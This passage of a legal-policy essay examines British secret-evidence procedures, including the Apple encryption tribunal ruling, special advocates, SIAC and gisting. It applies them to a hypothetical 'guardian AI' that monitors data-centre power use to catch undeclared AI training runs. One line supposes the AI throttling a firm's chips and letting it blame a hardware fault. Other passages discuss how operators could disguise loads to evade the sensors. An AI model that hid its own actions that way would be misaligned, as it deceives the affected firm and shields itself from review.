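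The government argued that abandoning its "neither confirm nor deny" (NCND) policy would help "hostile actors". Its witness said that ministers and officials had kept to the policy throughout, and that inquiries into the newspaper reports had identified no government source. The Administrative Court Blog points out that the government gave no details of those inquiries. The government also produced no assessment that the disclosures of April 2025 had caused any damage, though they were 17 months old by the hearing.

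On 19 November 2026 the tribunal ruled that the government had failed to show that confirming the notice's existence would damage national security, and the tribunal then confirmed it. The judges did not accept that ministers and officials had kept silent, because *The Times* and the *Financial Times* had attributed their reports to government sources. The tribunal inferred that ministers, senior officials or ministers' political advisers had authorised those briefings. The government had also allowed Apple to brief senior American officials, which the judges considered another clear departure from the policy of neither confirming nor denying (NCND) (Stanciuc, 2026, *UK can't keep its Apple encryption order secret, tribunal rules*).

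They also found that confirming the notice would do little damage, if any, because very little was left to protect. "Anyone with even a passing interest" in the subject already knew about it, they wrote, and a person could learn of it by asking Google's chatbot.

Keenan and Basri believe that, before this ruling, no British court or tribunal had confirmed a specific surveillance order against the government's wishes. Until then, a government could withdraw or settle rather than abandon NCND in court. But the ruling is narrower than this suggests. *Julian Milford KC, Christopher Knight KC and Raphael Hogarth in Apple case* (Crane, 2026), a note from a barristers' chambers with lawyers on both sides, attributes the decision to the government's failure to prove its case after it had already departed from its own policy. The judges restated the usual deference to the government. It might have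 won if it had actually kept quiet, or had at least given a full account of its leak inquiries.

Much about the notice is still secret. The judges agreed that publishing all the material would damage national security, but they did not agree that every detail must therefore stay secret, and they will decide later which details can come out. They have not yet decided whether the notice is lawful. The parties expect a full hearing in the first half of 2027, and Stanciuc reports that the tribunal can decide two of Apple's five grounds entirely in public: whether the power extends to interception outside the UK, and whether the government can use it to regulate the security that a company offers its customers.

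The campaign groups can now argue about actual facts instead of assumed ones, as Liberty (2026) had asked. The government may also have benefited. After the ruling, a spokesperson told Martin that the notice "simply requires" Apple to maintain its existing ability to help police and intelligence agencies. Ministers could not have made that defence while they were refusing to say whether the notice existed.

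### When silence protects a secret

The best argument for neither confirming nor denying (NCND) is that refusing to answer only when there is something to hide reveals the secret. Suppose a guardian AI has hidden sensors at 10 of 100 data centres, and every operator asks whether its site has one. If the AI truthfully answers "no" to 90 operators and "no comment" to the other ten, those ten know that they have a sensor. If it answers "no comment" to everyone, each operator still knows only that there is a 10% chance its site has one.

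Reassuring some operators also reveals information about the others. Suppose the enforcer truthfully tells half of the 90 operators without sensors that they have none. The remaining 55 operators, ten of whom have sensors, get no comment, so each can infer about an 18% chance of having one. Each truthful denial makes silence stronger evidence of a sensor. A government may therefore want to stay silent even when the truth is harmless. British governments have taken this approach to intercepting communications since the nineteenth century.

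A government may have a reason to stay silent even about something everybody knows. If tribunals confirmed every accurate press report about a secret order, readers would conclude that any report a tribunal declined to confirm was false. A hostile state could plant stories, encourage lawsuits and watch which stories the tribunal confirmed, much as operators could use appeals to find a detection threshold. This is a better objection to the Apple ruling than the claim that criminals learned from it.

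The reply is that secrecy about a known fact protects nothing. Confirming that a site has a sensor probably won't change what its operator does if the operator is already 99% sure, but could lead it to disguise its loads if it had seen only a 10% chance. The reply therefore holds only if the fact is really known, since rumours can be wrong and an official statement removes the remaining doubt. In Apple's case there was hardly any doubt left, because the company had withdrawn a security feature from a whole country and the US Director of National Intelligence had discussed the demand in public.

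The tribunal's reasoning also partly addresses the worry about planted stories. The tribunal relied heavily on briefings that it believed the government had authorised, and a hostile state can't manufacture those. An enforcer can keep the benefits of consistent silence if it actually stays silent. The worry would return if later tribunals confirmed secrets from press coverage alone.

### Whether a capability exists and how it works

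The tribunal confirmed that the notice existed without revealing what it required, and a guardian AI could often do the same for a detection method. It could admit that it monitors power use at data centres while hiding where the sensors are, how they work and which changes in load they can distinguish. The operator accused over March would then know it had a power measurement to question. It could show how much power its weather models normally draw, or ask whether the readings might include power used by the building next door.

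Secrecy is harder to justify for a wide-reaching power than for an individual operation. Andrew Dwyer, a lecturer in information security whose view Martin reports, argued that an order that could remove an encryption service from millions of people shouldn't have the same protection as a live operation. The public needs to know that a power exists to debate whether an enforcer should have it, but it usually doesn't need to know where each sensor is.

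Sometimes, however, the valuable secret is that the capability exists. The operator in the deterrence example complies as long as the chance of detection stays above 20%, and the enforcer currently catches 40% of undeclared runs. If confirming that it monitors electricity would lower this only to 36%, because operators still wouldn't know what to disguise, the operator remains deterred and the enforcer has little reason to refuse. But if operators had never imagined that anyone could read their power use from outside, the same admission might prompt them all to look for sensors and lower the rate to 15%, which is too low to deter this operator.

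A judge could ask the enforcer to estimate its detection rate if only the capability's existence were public, and again if the working details were public too. The Apple ruling would be little help to an operator in the 15% case, because it concerned a notice that had been in the newspapers for 21 months. The enforcer would have a sound reason to admit nothing, and the operator would have to answer evidence from a measurement it had never heard of.

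## How a closed hearing works and what a special advocate can do

If a judge lets the enforcer rely on power readings that the operator may not see, someone else has to challenge them. In a British closed hearing, a special advocate does this. The role came out of a ruling about a man who had no one to challenge the secret evidence against him.

### Chahal and the Canadian model

In 1990 the Home Secretary decided to deport Karamjit Singh Chahal, a Sikh activist from India who lived in Britain, as a threat to national security. Chahal could not appeal to a tribunal, so three advisers reviewed the decision instead. They heard him in person but did not let him bring a lawyer, and he received only an outline of the allegations. Their advice was secret, and the Home Secretary could ignore it.

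In *Chahal v United Kingdom* (1996), the European Court of Human Rights held that this panel was not a court and that no British court had properly reviewed his detention, which by then had lasted more than six years. The judges accepted that some evidence might have to stay confidential, but they thought a state could protect it and still give the detainee a real hearing. They pointed to Canada where, as they understood it, a security-cleared lawyer took the excluded person's place, cross-examined the witnesses and helped the court test the state's case.

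The judges appear to have confused two Canadian bodies. Their judgment named the Federal Court, which had no cleared lawyers. The cleared lawyers worked for the Security Intelligence Review Committee, a watchdog, and could still question the person after reading the secret file, as long as their questions revealed nothing secret. The British Parliament copied the role in 1997, when it created the Special Immigration Appeals Commission (SIAC), but the British lawyers never had the same freedom to ask questions.

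### An appeal to SIAC

SIAC hears appeals against deportation, exclusion and loss of citizenship in national security cases. A senior judge, an immigration judge and someone with experience of security work normally sit together.

Suppose the Home Secretary decides to deport a man for raising money for a terrorist group. The evidence is a set of bank transfers and an informer's report. The decision letter tells him little more than that his presence is bad for national security, and he appeals.

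The Home Secretary's lawyers now divide their evidence. They put the bank transfers in an open statement, which the man and his own lawyers receive, and the informer's report in the closed file. They also have to look for material that helps him, which may end up in the closed file too.

The Attorney General then appoints a special advocate. For roughly the last 20 years, the appellant has almost always chosen the advocate, according to the High Court judgment *Al-Libi v Home Office & others* (Chamberlain, 2026). The advocate represents the appellant's interests but doesn't take instructions from him and isn't responsible to him.

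At first the two can talk freely, but the advocate has read only the open statement, so the conversation is partly guesswork. The man will explain the bank transfers, which he knows about, but he may not mention a quarrel with a former business partner because he doesn't know that the partner is the informer.

The man and the advocate can communicate freely until the advocate receives the closed file. After that, the man can still write to the advocate through his solicitor, but the advocate needs permission to do more than acknowledge the letter.

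The advocate next goes through the closed file and argues, item by item, that the man could safely see the document, an edited version or a summary. The government's lawyers agree to some of these requests, and SIAC rules on the rest in the man's absence. If SIAC rules against the government on an item, the Home Secretary can withdraw it instead of handing it over, although SIAC may then require a concession on the point the item was meant to prove. The man can answer anything that is released, and his answer may give the advocate new grounds to ask for more disclosure.

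The main hearing has two parts. In the open part, the man's own lawyers question the government's witness, often an MI5 officer behind a screen, who refuses to answer any question related to the closed file. Then the man, his lawyers and the public leave, and the special advocate questions the witness about the informer.

SIAC writes an open judgment and a closed one, which the man can't read. If the informer's report decided the case, he may learn only that he lost and that the reasons are in the closed judgment.

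Appellants sometimes win. In March 2004 SIAC ruled in favour of a Libyan known as M, whom the government had detained without trial as a suspected terrorist, and the Court of Appeal upheld the ruling. Its judges thought the case showed that special advocates could secure justice for detainees despite the faults of the procedure. But M seems to have been the only person detained under that 2001 law to win an appeal on the evidence.

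Appellants' success rate at SIAC would be hard to interpret. A low rate could mean that ministers bring only strong cases, or that appellants can't defend themselves. Ministers can also drop a weak case before SIAC decides it, which removes a likely government defeat from the count.

### Civil claims under the 2013 Act

SIAC's rules provide for closed evidence from the start. In the higher civil courts, a judge must first declare that a party may apply to withhold material in the case. The government must then apply again to keep particular documents closed. The Ministry of Justice's *Independent report on the operation of closed material procedure* (2022), by the retired judge Sir Duncan Ouseley, explains that these rules cover damages claims and challenges to official decisions, but not criminal cases. The person excluded is therefore often the one who brought the case.

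The Ministry of Justice's *Report on the use of closed material procedure* (2026) records 13 applications for a declaration and 16 declarations in the year to 24 June 2025. Seven of the declarations answered applications from earlier years. Nobody applied to revoke a declaration, and no judge revoked one.

Eleven of the 13 applications came in cases about Afghans who wanted to move to Britain or bring relatives there, mostly under a relocation policy. Another came in a damages claim, and the last came in FTDI Holding Limited's challenge to an order under the National Security and Investment Act 2021, which lets ministers block or unwind business deals. FTDI's position is the closest to the data-centre operator's, since each is a company fighting an order that the authorities justify partly with secret evidence.

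A minister asked for a closed procedure in FTDI's case on 12 December 2024, and the court allowed it four days later. Other cases take much longer. Two people who sued the police in Northern Ireland for wrongful arrest faced an application for a closed procedure in January 2016. The court took four years to decide a later application about which material could stay closed, and it dismissed their claims in 2025, nine years after the first application. An operator whose chips are idle couldn't wait that long.

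The absence of revocations may mean that judges choose suitable cases, or that a declaration is hard to revoke once everyone has organised the case around it. The 2013 Act requires the court to review each declaration after the parties have dealt with disclosure, so a judge has to consider revocation even if nobody applies for it.

The report gives little information about who wins. For most finished cases, the outcome column reads only "Concluded". It shows who won at trial in just one case, the Northern Irish arrest case, which the police won.

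Claimants sometimes agree to a closed procedure or request one. In 2021 a solicitor for two people suing over the alleged smuggling of weapons to loyalist paramilitaries applied for one, and the court granted it the same day. Claimants whose best evidence is secret may prefer a closed procedure to losing that evidence under public interest immunity.

### The advocate's two jobs

A special advocate tries to get closed material released to the appellant, and tests whatever stays closed.

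The first job often matters more, because the appellant can usually answer an allegation better than the advocate can. In the data-centre case, an advocate might find that an engineering journal had described the same kind of power sensor years ago, and argue that the enforcer had no secret left to protect. Or the advocate might propose deleting the sensor's location and showing the operator the readings for a single day. A claim that disclosure would help violators is much harder to dispute, because courts give great weight to the government's view of such risks and the advocate has no intelligence staff to produce a rival assessment.

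Special advocates also argue about where the government should search for documents. In the *Al-Libi* case, Abu Faraj al-Libi, a prisoner at Guantanamo Bay, is suing the British government because he believes that MI5 and MI6 supplied questions for his interrogators while American forces were torturing him at secret prisons. In 2025 his special advocates argued that the government's proposed search was too narrow and should start from what it had already found for a similar claim by another prisoner, Abu Zubaydah. In December Chamberlain largely agreed. Al-Libi's own lawyers also thought the search was too narrow, but they hadn't seen the documents from Abu Zubaydah's case.

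Special advocates test the evidence using the ordinary skills of a barrister. They can notice that two reports from supposedly separate sources repeat the same mistake, that an informer was in prison on the day of the meeting he described, or that an intelligence assessment was worded more confidently each time somebody summarised it. But they depend on the government to give them a complete and honest file, and the government has sometimes misled them.

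### Questions the advocate cannot ask

Suppose the special advocate in the data-centre case reads the closed file and wonders whether the sensor picked up the supply to the building next door. The obvious way to check is to ask the operator whether the two buildings share a cable, but asking would reveal that the enforcer had measured the operator's electricity.

An advocate who has seen closed material needs permission to ask the excluded party anything about the case. *Closed material procedure* (2024), the UK government's response to the Ouseley review, describes how this works in civil claims. The court rules required the advocate to apply to the court. Since 2016 an informal arrangement has also let advocates send a proposed message straight to the government's lawyers, who can agree to it after a security check. This is quicker, but it shows the other side what the advocate is thinking.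 For example, if an advocate asks to raise the shared cable, the enforcer can prepare an answer about it.

Court rules could reduce this problem by having every advocate in a data-centre appeal take the operator through the same long questionnaire before opening the closed file. It would cover cables, cooling, network traffic, staff rotas and recent repairs. The operator would learn nothing about the closed file from a question about cables, because every operator gets that question. This only works for explanations that somebody thought of in advance, and a judge would probably also miss the unusual ones.

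Calling witnesses is difficult for a similar reason. The rules allow special advocates to present evidence, but the natural witness is usually the appellant, who can't be told what there is to rebut. When ministers proposed extending closed procedures to civil claims in 2011, the special advocates complained that they could not in practice call evidence. Late disclosure makes this worse. Ouseley recommended that advocates in Northern Ireland receive closed witnesses' written statements well before the hearing, so that they would have time to seek further disclosure and get the excluded party's response. The UK government refused, mainly because Northern Ireland's civil courts don't generally require the parties to exchange such statements in damages claims.

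Access to experts matters most when the evidence is technical. A good barrister can question an informer's honesty without specialist help, but probably can't tell an AI training run from a weather model by looking at a graph of power use.

Statistics can mislead a lawyer just as easily. Suppose the enforcer's closed statement reports that its detector catches nine in ten undeclared training runs and wrongly flags only one harmless load in a hundred. A statistician would ask how common undeclared runs are, because that affects how much a flag proves. If 10 of 1,000 loads are undeclared runs, the detector flags 9 of them and about 10 of the 990 harmless loads, so slightly more than half of the operators it flags have done nothing wrong.

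An engineer would also ask whether the enforcer tested the detector on weather models or only on easier cases such as web servers, whether anyone has calibrated the sensor since it was installed, and whether the raw readings could fit some other computation equally well. The operator employs people who would ask these questions immediately, but the procedure excludes them.

An independent expert would need a security clearance, permission to see the case file, and enough knowledge of an unusual sensor to find fault with it. Most people who meet all three conditions will have worked for the agency that built the sensor. A university expert might know the physics but lack the clearance and the permission. If the advocate can't find anyone, the enforcer's engineer will be the only person in the closed hearing who understands the sensor.

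### Experience as a problem

Security rules make it somewhat harder for an advocate to build expertise by taking many similar cases. Before each appointment, officials carry out a "taint check" to find out whether the advocate has seen secrets in earlier cases that they might accidentally reveal to the new client. The UK government says the check implies no suspicion of misconduct, and wants one for every appointment, including a lawyer's first.

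An advocate who learned about the power sensor in one operator's appeal might reveal it to the next operator by asking an oddly specific question about cables during the free conversation. But if the enforcer uses the same sensor against 50 operators, the check could exclude the advocates who understand the sensor.

Chamberlain concluded in *Al-Libi* that an advocate also needs permission to use closed documents from one case in another, either from the court or from the party that supplied them. The judge accepted that advocates had sometimes used what they knew from one case to show that the government was withholding material in another, and did not want to stop them. This seems a workable compromise, as long as the judge decides promptly.

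Past rulings are hard to find as well. Closed judgments sometimes settle points of law that matter in later cases. The Royal Courts of Justice in London keep a paper library of these judgments, but the UK government admits it has not worked as intended. Lawyers on both sides therefore rely on colleagues' memories of old cases. In 2024 the government promised searchable electronic databases but gave no date for them. A guardian AI could recall every ruling from the cases it had taken part in, so its opponents would need access to at least the same rulings.

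### The advocates' complaints and the Ouseley review

Some of the first people to have special advocates didn't trust them. The Attorney General and the other law officers appointed the advocates, but were also the chief legal advisers to the ministers who were detaining the appellants. According to Chamberlain, some appellants, including the preacher Abu Qatada in 2004, responded by refusing to take part at all. After an inquiry by a parliamentary committee, the government let excluded people choose their advocates. In 2006 it also set up a Special Advocates' Support Office, which handles the closed documents. The office is part of the Government Legal Department, whose other lawyers represent the government in the same cases, but it is supposed to work independently of them.

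Special advocates became some of the system's best-informed critics. *Government has still not made case for “inherently unfair” secret trials* (UK Human Rights Blog, 2012) reported that those working under the existing rules saw no case for extending closed procedures to other kinds of civil claim. Parliament extended the procedures anyway, but required a review after five years.

That review should have begun soon after June 2018, but the government did not commission it until February 2021. Thirty-three special advocates, who between them had worked on every case under the 2013 Act, made a joint submission. The UK Human Rights Blog's *Secret Justice* (2021) reports that the security clearance they needed to publish it arrived six days before the deadline for evidence. The advocates also reported objections to their speaking publicly about closed procedures at all. In December 2021 they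 replied to the government's own evidence to the review, which, according to the UK Human Rights Blog's *Secret Justice Review* (2021), was still unpublished.

Ouseley, a former chair of SIAC, concluded that the 2013 Act was achieving its aims and that most of the fears critics had expressed in Parliament had not come true. But the terms of his review covered only how the Act was working, not whether Parliament should have passed it, so his favourable conclusion doesn't answer the advocates' objection in principle.

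The review also made 20 recommendations, many of them about advocates' working conditions. The UK government replied in May 2024, on the last day before Parliament dissolved for an election. According to the Law Gazette, ministers claimed to be taking forward 16 of the 20. One of those they rejected would have let special advocates attend settlement talks. The government thought advocates would have little to do there, since such talks concentrate on open matters, and saw a security risk in bringing people who know secrets to an ordinary meeting room. However, the closed file may largely determine what a claim is worth. The government knows what is in the file, but the claimant has to guess if the only independent lawyer who has read it is absent from the talks.

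On 15 April 2024, 25 special advocates, including 16 King's Counsel (senior barristers), told the Attorney General that they would accept no new appointments (McCullough, 2024). They were a substantial majority of those in practice. Angus McCullough, who had been a special advocate since 2002, distinguished the unfairness that comes with any secret evidence from the additional unfairness caused by poor support. The UK Human Rights Blog's *Secret Justice* (2024) reports the complaint that pay rates had not changed since 2001. But withdrawing the advocates first hurts the people excluded from closed hearings. Rozenberg pointed to a recent High Court order that might fail if nobody would act for a former civil servant suspected of leaking secrets.

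In *Washed-up*, the barrister McCullough (2024) called the government's response profoundly disappointing and said that returning to the role depended on implementing Ouseley's recommendations. Some of them have since been implemented. New court rules took effect in September 2025, and LexisNexis' *England and Wales Dispute Resolution* (2025) reports that they widened the range of people a special advocate may contact. The Civil Procedure Rule Committee (2025) approved a further rule for April 2026, under which advocates can file a closed "position statement" setting out their case. Like several of the changes, this rule mostly formalised what advocates were already doing. In October 2025 the committee was still unsure whether to issue the formal guidance that Ouseley had recommended.

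Neither the advocates nor the government seems to have announced an end to the refusal, but closed cases have continued. Al-Libi's advocates took on the case within weeks of the April 2024 letter, and courts issued 16 declarations in the year from June 2024. The courts may be relying on the minority who never joined the refusal, or some of the 25 may have gone back to work.

### The files in the safe

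In January 2026 government officials opened a special advocate's safe and removed files that she was using against the government.

The advocate was Rachel Toney, one of the two acting for al-Libi. She had also acted for Abu Zubaydah, whose claim the government settled in July 2025, and she still had files from that case in the safe at her chambers. She had twice asked officials to collect them. When nobody came, she used the files, and her notes on them, to argue for a wider search in al-Libi's case. Chamberlain, who was hearing the case, thought this was obvious to everyone at the closed hearings, and nobody objected.

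MI6 had asked for the files before it knew about this, but its requests became urgent afterwards. In January Toney proposed keeping the files for another month, until the next hearing, and said she might ask the judge for permission. An MI6 lawyer replied that the service's trust in her had been "dented". Lawyers at MI5 and MI6 discussed referring her to her vetting officer, her professional regulator or the Attorney General.

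On 20 January a government security officer emailed her at 14:08 to say that a team would come that day. She answered at 14:31 that she was away, that they would need her help to find the right papers, and that she did not agree to them removing her own notes. The officer had already left and didn't see the reply. The team arrived some time after three o'clock, and staff at her chambers let them in. They included a member of the legal team defending the government against al-Libi. They took the files and deleted a folder from her secure laptop. They also briefly removed papers she held for a different tribunal.

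Chamberlain found that the officials had not broken the law or acted for an improper purpose, and that no government lawyer had read Toney's notes, which went into tamper-proof bags. But the judge also found five serious faults, and said it was "glaringly inappropriate" that anyone from the opposing legal team had looked through the safe. The support office should have resisted but didn't. The government returned the files after a hearing in February, and its most senior lawyer apologised for "a collective failure". At a hearing in March, the government's barrister finally confirmed that Toney had done nothing wrong. Officials are now drafting a protocol for collecting such material.

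In 2011 the UK Supreme Court had rejected an argument that the support office was too close to the government's own lawyers. Lord Mance thought that any gap in the separation between the two would come to light at once. This gap did, but only because the officials were so open about it. A secret search of an advocate's laptop might have gone unnoticed.

A guardian AI would make this separation harder. If the enforcer supplied the secure computer on which the advocate read its evidence, it could see which pages the advocate reread and read the advocate's notes without any official visiting the safe. The computers, storage and support staff would therefore have to belong to someone else.

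### Canada, Guantanamo and lawyers for the tribunal

Canada adopted special advocates in 2008, after its Supreme Court struck down a procedure under which only the judge could test secret evidence against foreigners facing deportation. It drew on the British system, which Britain had meant to base on Canadian practice. Canadian advocates also need permission to discuss the case after they have read the closed file, but they ask a judge, and in *Canada v Harkat* (2014) the Supreme Court told judges to be generous. A judge should refuse only if the government shows a real rather than speculative risk that the conversation would reveal something harmful. Judges may also let advocates question a secret informer in person, though only as a last resort.

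The disclosure stage can decide a Canadian case. In 2009 a judge ordered the government to release more of its evidence against Adil Charkaoui, a Moroccan whom it had accused of links to al-Qaeda. Ministers withdrew the evidence, conceded that what remained was too weak, and lost the case. An enforcer in the data-centre case might also withdraw evidence if keeping its sensor secret mattered more to it than one conviction.

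At Guantanamo Bay, the United States lets a detainee's own lawyers read much of the classified evidence if they pass a security check. They can keep meeting their client afterwards, but they may not pass on anything classified. A lawyer who has read that the client attended a camp in May can therefore ask, in general terms, where the client spent that spring, and follow up on the answer. A British special advocate would have to get permission before asking that question.

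This gives the detainee a lawyer who owes loyalty to nobody else, but secrecy then depends on the lawyer's self-control. A careful client might learn a good deal from the order of the lawyer's questions or from a sudden interest in one month. Governments accept the risk partly because the clients are locked up and officials can control whom they talk to, whereas a data-centre operator could tell its competitors the same day. Even at Guantanamo the lawyers don't see everything, because in the military trials the government can ask a judge to approve a summary in place of an original document. But the law there requires the accused to see any evidence that the prosecution uses at trial, so a conviction can't rest on a file that only the lawyers have read.

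Detainees who challenged their imprisonment in the ordinary federal courts could not see the classified evidence, although their lawyers could. They won more than half of the early cases. In 2010 an appeals court criticised a trial judge for examining each piece of evidence separately instead of weighing it all together, and later rulings required judges to presume that official intelligence records were accurate. After that, detainees won very few cases, even though their lawyers had the same access as before. The strongest cases may have come first, which would explain part of the fall. But even a lawyer who can read everything and talk to the client can do little to help if the judge presumes that the records are accurate.

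The Investigatory Powers Tribunal uses its own lawyer instead of special advocates, as it did in the Apple case. Chamberlain explains that such a lawyer acts at the tribunal's direction and not in the interest of any party. This makes representation weaker, because the tribunal could just as well ask the lawyer for a neutral summary of the arguments.

A special advocate needs a party to represent, as Serjeants' Inn Chambers points out in a note on litigation over a leak of Afghans' personal data. From September 2023 a court order hid both the leak and the order itself, so the people whom the leak had put in danger did not know they had a reason to go to court. If a guardian AI throttled a firm's chips and let the firm blame a hardware fault, there would be no appellant for a special advocate to represent, but a lawyer who answered to the tribunal could still question what the enforcer had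 done.

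## Gisting: how much of the case must be disclosed

A special advocate who can't ask the operator about a shared cable has to rely on what the operator said earlier, and the operator can say little without knowing what the enforcer alleges. Courts deal with this by making the government give the excluded person a summary of the closed material, a practice lawyers call "gisting".

British statutes don't say how much a gist must contain. The law on control orders, like the 2013 Act, kept out anything that would be harmful to disclose, so a gist could be almost empty. In 2009 the European Court of Human Rights set a minimum.

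### The men who knew about the money

The European Court of Human Rights set the minimum for disclosure in *A. and Others v. the United Kingdom* (2009). After the 11 September 2001 attacks, Britain detained eleven foreign men without trial on suspicion of terrorism. Nine of them complained that SIAC could uphold their detention using evidence they had never seen.

The judges reasoned that a special advocate cannot usefully help a detainee who knows too little about the allegations to give "effective instructions". They gave the example of a man accused of attending a terrorist training camp at a stated place between stated dates, who could offer an alibi or another reason for being there without knowing who reported him. But if the open case consists only of general assertions and the decision rests solely or decisively on closed evidence, the hearing is unfair.

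The court then examined the nine cases. Five men lost on this point because the government had told them about particular purchases of telecommunications equipment, particular documents, and meetings with named suspects on given dates. Two men won because the government had alleged little more in its open case than that they belonged to named extremist groups.

The remaining two also won, although they knew a good deal about the case against them. The government accused both of raising money for groups linked to al-Qaeda. It showed one of them evidence that large sums had passed through his bank account, and the other evidence that he had raised money through fraud. But it withheld the evidence connecting the money to terrorism. The detentions depended on that connection, because moving money is usually legal and fraud isn't terrorism.

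The court found no sign of excessive secrecy in any of these cases. The four hearings were unfair even if the government had good reasons for everything it withheld.

An enforcer could easily repeat the government's mistake over the money. Suppose it tells a data-centre operator that the operator's chips ran at full load for most of March. The operator agrees, because weather models also run chips at full load. The alleged violation is that the load was training, and if the enforcer keeps everything about that allegation closed, the operator is in much the same position as the two men.

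### The AF (No 3) duty

Less than four months later, nine judges in the House of Lords applied the Strasbourg ruling in *Secretary of State for the Home Department v AF (No 3)* (2009). Three men under control orders, known as AF, AN and AE, said their hearings had been unfair. The government had told AE that he had "a considerable jihadi pedigree" and had taken part in terrorist training before he came to Britain. He could hardly answer these allegations except by denying them.

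AF could explain the contacts he knew about, and everyone accepted that the open evidence gave no reasonable grounds for suspecting him. The rest of the case was closed. A High Court judge found one part of it so strong that he was sure AF could have had no answer. Under an unclear 2007 House of Lords ruling, the control order might have survived because telling AF about the allegation would have made no difference to the result.

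The judges in *AF (No 3)* held that the suspect must know enough about the allegations to give the special advocate effective instructions, however convincing the closed evidence looks. This is the AF (No 3) duty. Lord Brown, one of the nine judges, said that it requires disclosure of the substance of the essential allegation. The duty gives the suspect no right to the documents, the informers' names or an account of how the government found out.

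If the judge decides that a gist falls short, the government can disclose more or stop relying on the material.

Lord Hoffmann agreed to this "with very considerable regret". He thought the Strasbourg court was wrong to impose a rigid rule where the answer should depend on the case, and feared the rule might destroy the control order system. He was willing to accept some risk of error, because a justice system that freed a thousand guilty people for fear of convicting one innocent person might not protect the public.

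Lord Phillips, who gave the leading judgment, shared his belief that experienced judges could have identified the unanswerable cases without much risk of injustice, but did not want to rely on judges to tell those cases from weaker ones. Lord Justice Sedley had been more sceptical in the court below. He said it was "seductively easy" to believe that a case has no answer after hearing only one side, and recalled how often ten minutes of well-informed cross-examination had discredited a witness who seemed unshakeable.

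Parliament replaced control orders with a milder kind of order in 2011, and the courts still require ministers to give suspects a gist of the case. Ministers can therefore restrict at least some suspects while meeting this duty. Nobody outside government knows how many orders ministers have decided not to seek because the gist would have revealed too much.

### What stays closed

Judges apply the duty only after deciding what would be harmful to disclose. The special advocates in *AF (No 3)* said this earlier stage was strict in control order cases. Judges assumed that anything the suspect learned would reach the whole world. They refused disclosure even if it might only make him suspect a particular source, or strengthen a suspicion he already had, so the government didn't have to tell a man that it had tapped his phone even if he already thought so. Judges didn't weigh the damage to the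 suspect's defence at this stage, and the advocates said they lost the vast majority of these arguments.

The judge then considers whether the suspect could give effective instructions based on what is left. Fairness can require the disclosure of harmful material only at this point.

If the enforcer's court worked the same way, an operator that had correctly guessed there was a power sensor would get no confirmation at the first stage. At the second stage, it would be entitled to know the allegation, but it would learn about the readings, the sensor or the detection threshold only if it couldn't answer the allegation without them. This duty is easier for an enforcer to meet than Lord Hoffmann's warning suggests, because the method is usually what it most wants to hide.

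### Where the duty applies

Kashif Tariq was an immigration officer. In August 2006 police arrested his brother and a cousin while investigating a plot to attack transatlantic flights. The police released the brother without charge, but a jury later convicted the cousin of conspiracy to murder. Nothing suggested that Tariq was involved, but the Home Office withdrew his security clearance, and he sued for racial and religious discrimination.

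The Home Office told Tariq in general terms that terrorist suspects might press him to find out whether they were on a watch list, or to smuggle things past airport security. The lower courts ordered it to give him the allegations in more detail. In *Home Office v Tariq* (2011), the UK Supreme Court set that order aside by eight to one. The tribunal could still decide that he needed a fuller gist, but he had no absolute right to one.

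Lord Mance gave several reasons. Tariq wasn't facing anything like imprisonment. He had also started the case himself, so the Home Office couldn't protect its secrets by dropping it. If the Home Office had to choose between revealing secrets and paying damages, people would have an incentive to bring weak claims. Or a court might decide, as in *Carnduff*, that it couldn't try the claim fairly, and Tariq would get nothing.

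If every damages claim carried a right to a gist, a firm could sue the enforcer over an invented grievance and get either money or information. But when an operator appeals against a suspension, the enforcer started the dispute and can end it by lifting the suspension.

*Tariq* also contains a warning about unnecessary redaction. A minister ordered the tribunal to shorten one paragraph of its reasons and remove another before Tariq saw them. Tariq received the full version eight weeks later. Lord Mance read the two paragraphs and thought neither seemed likely to affect national security.

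In *Haralambous* (2018), the UK Supreme Court considered search warrants under which police had seized material from premises in London. According to the UKSC Blog's *Case Preview*, Haralambous never received information that gave a lawful basis for the warrants or for keeping his property. The court held that a person in his position has no automatic right to a gist. A search is a short intrusion and does not determine anyone's guilt, and if a prosecution follows, the accused will see the evidence used at trial.

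By the same reasoning, a guardian AI could inspect a data centre without giving its reasons, but would have to give the operator a gist if it then shut the centre down. The enforcer might try to avoid this by calling a shutdown something else. For example, if it seized the chips "for examination" and kept them for a year, the operator would lose as much business as under a suspension.

Companies can also benefit from the duty. Bank Mellat, an Iranian bank, fought British financial restrictions for years. Its best-known case on secrecy, from 2013, established that the Supreme Court could itself hold closed hearings. In a later ruling, *Bank Mellat (No 4)*, the Court of Appeal applied the duty to give a gist because the restrictions had such serious effects. The data-centre operator is in a similar position, since the authorities have stopped its business from operating normally.

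The High Court's *Amanat Ullah, R (on the application of) v National Crime Agency* (2023) extended the duty to money that nobody had formally frozen. Ullah, a Pakistani who says he was a rice trader, was captured in Baghdad in 2004 and spent about ten years in American custody. He sued the British government over his treatment, and it settled for a substantial sum in 2019. But the US Treasury had listed his name as an alias of Abdul Rehman al-Dakhil, a commander in the militant group Lashkar-e-Tayyiba. Ullah's solicitors could have committed a crime by sending him the money, so they asked the National Crime Agency for consent, and it refused. Ullah says he is not al-Dakhil.

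The government argued that it hadn't acted against Ullah, since it had only answered a question from his solicitors, and that the restriction was temporary. The judge, Mr Justice Jay, thought the restriction was better described as "indefinite". He regarded the refusal as equivalent to freezing Ullah's assets, and held that the duty applied.

Jay also explained that some information is so central that the person must have it whatever the risk. For less central information, the judge can weigh how much a detail would help the person against how much disclosing it would harm security.

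Jay then found that Ullah hadn't been told enough, although the open case gave al-Dakhil's organisation, his rank, and the region he was said to have commanded in 2016. Jay's detailed reasons are closed, but the difficulty is easy to see. Someone who says he has been mistaken for another man needs to know why the authorities think he is that man, and hearing more about what that man did helps him little.

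### Should the duty depend on the stakes?

There is a reasonable case for varying the duty, because a gist always carries some risk and it makes sense to accept more risk to protect someone from years of detention than from a brief search. *Tariq*'s distinction between suing the state and being its target also makes sense.

Hooper's *A core irreducible minimum?* argues that judges have applied the duty to give a gist inconsistently, so people often lack its protection when their circumstances are most serious. Deportation is the clearest example. A man whom Britain wants to expel as a danger to national security may lose his home and be separated from his family, yet he has no guaranteed right to a gist before SIAC, while a bank under financial restrictions does. In *AF (No 3)*, Lord Brown explained the position in deportation cases mainly by saying that the European right to a fair trial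 doesn't cover them. That explains the law, but most people would still lose more by being deported than by having an account frozen.

A smaller oddity in *Ullah* is that, as Jay noted, Ullah would have had no right to a gist in his original claim for damages, yet he gained one when he tried to collect the settlement. The distinction between suing and defending explains this, but in both cases Ullah had to answer much the same suspicion to get the same money.

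The Strasbourg court has not always tied disclosure to the stakes either. In a 2010 Lithuanian case, it found a violation when a man lost his gun licence because of a police file he couldn't see. Lord Mance attributed that result to Lithuanian law, which itself forbade courts to rely on secret files in this way.

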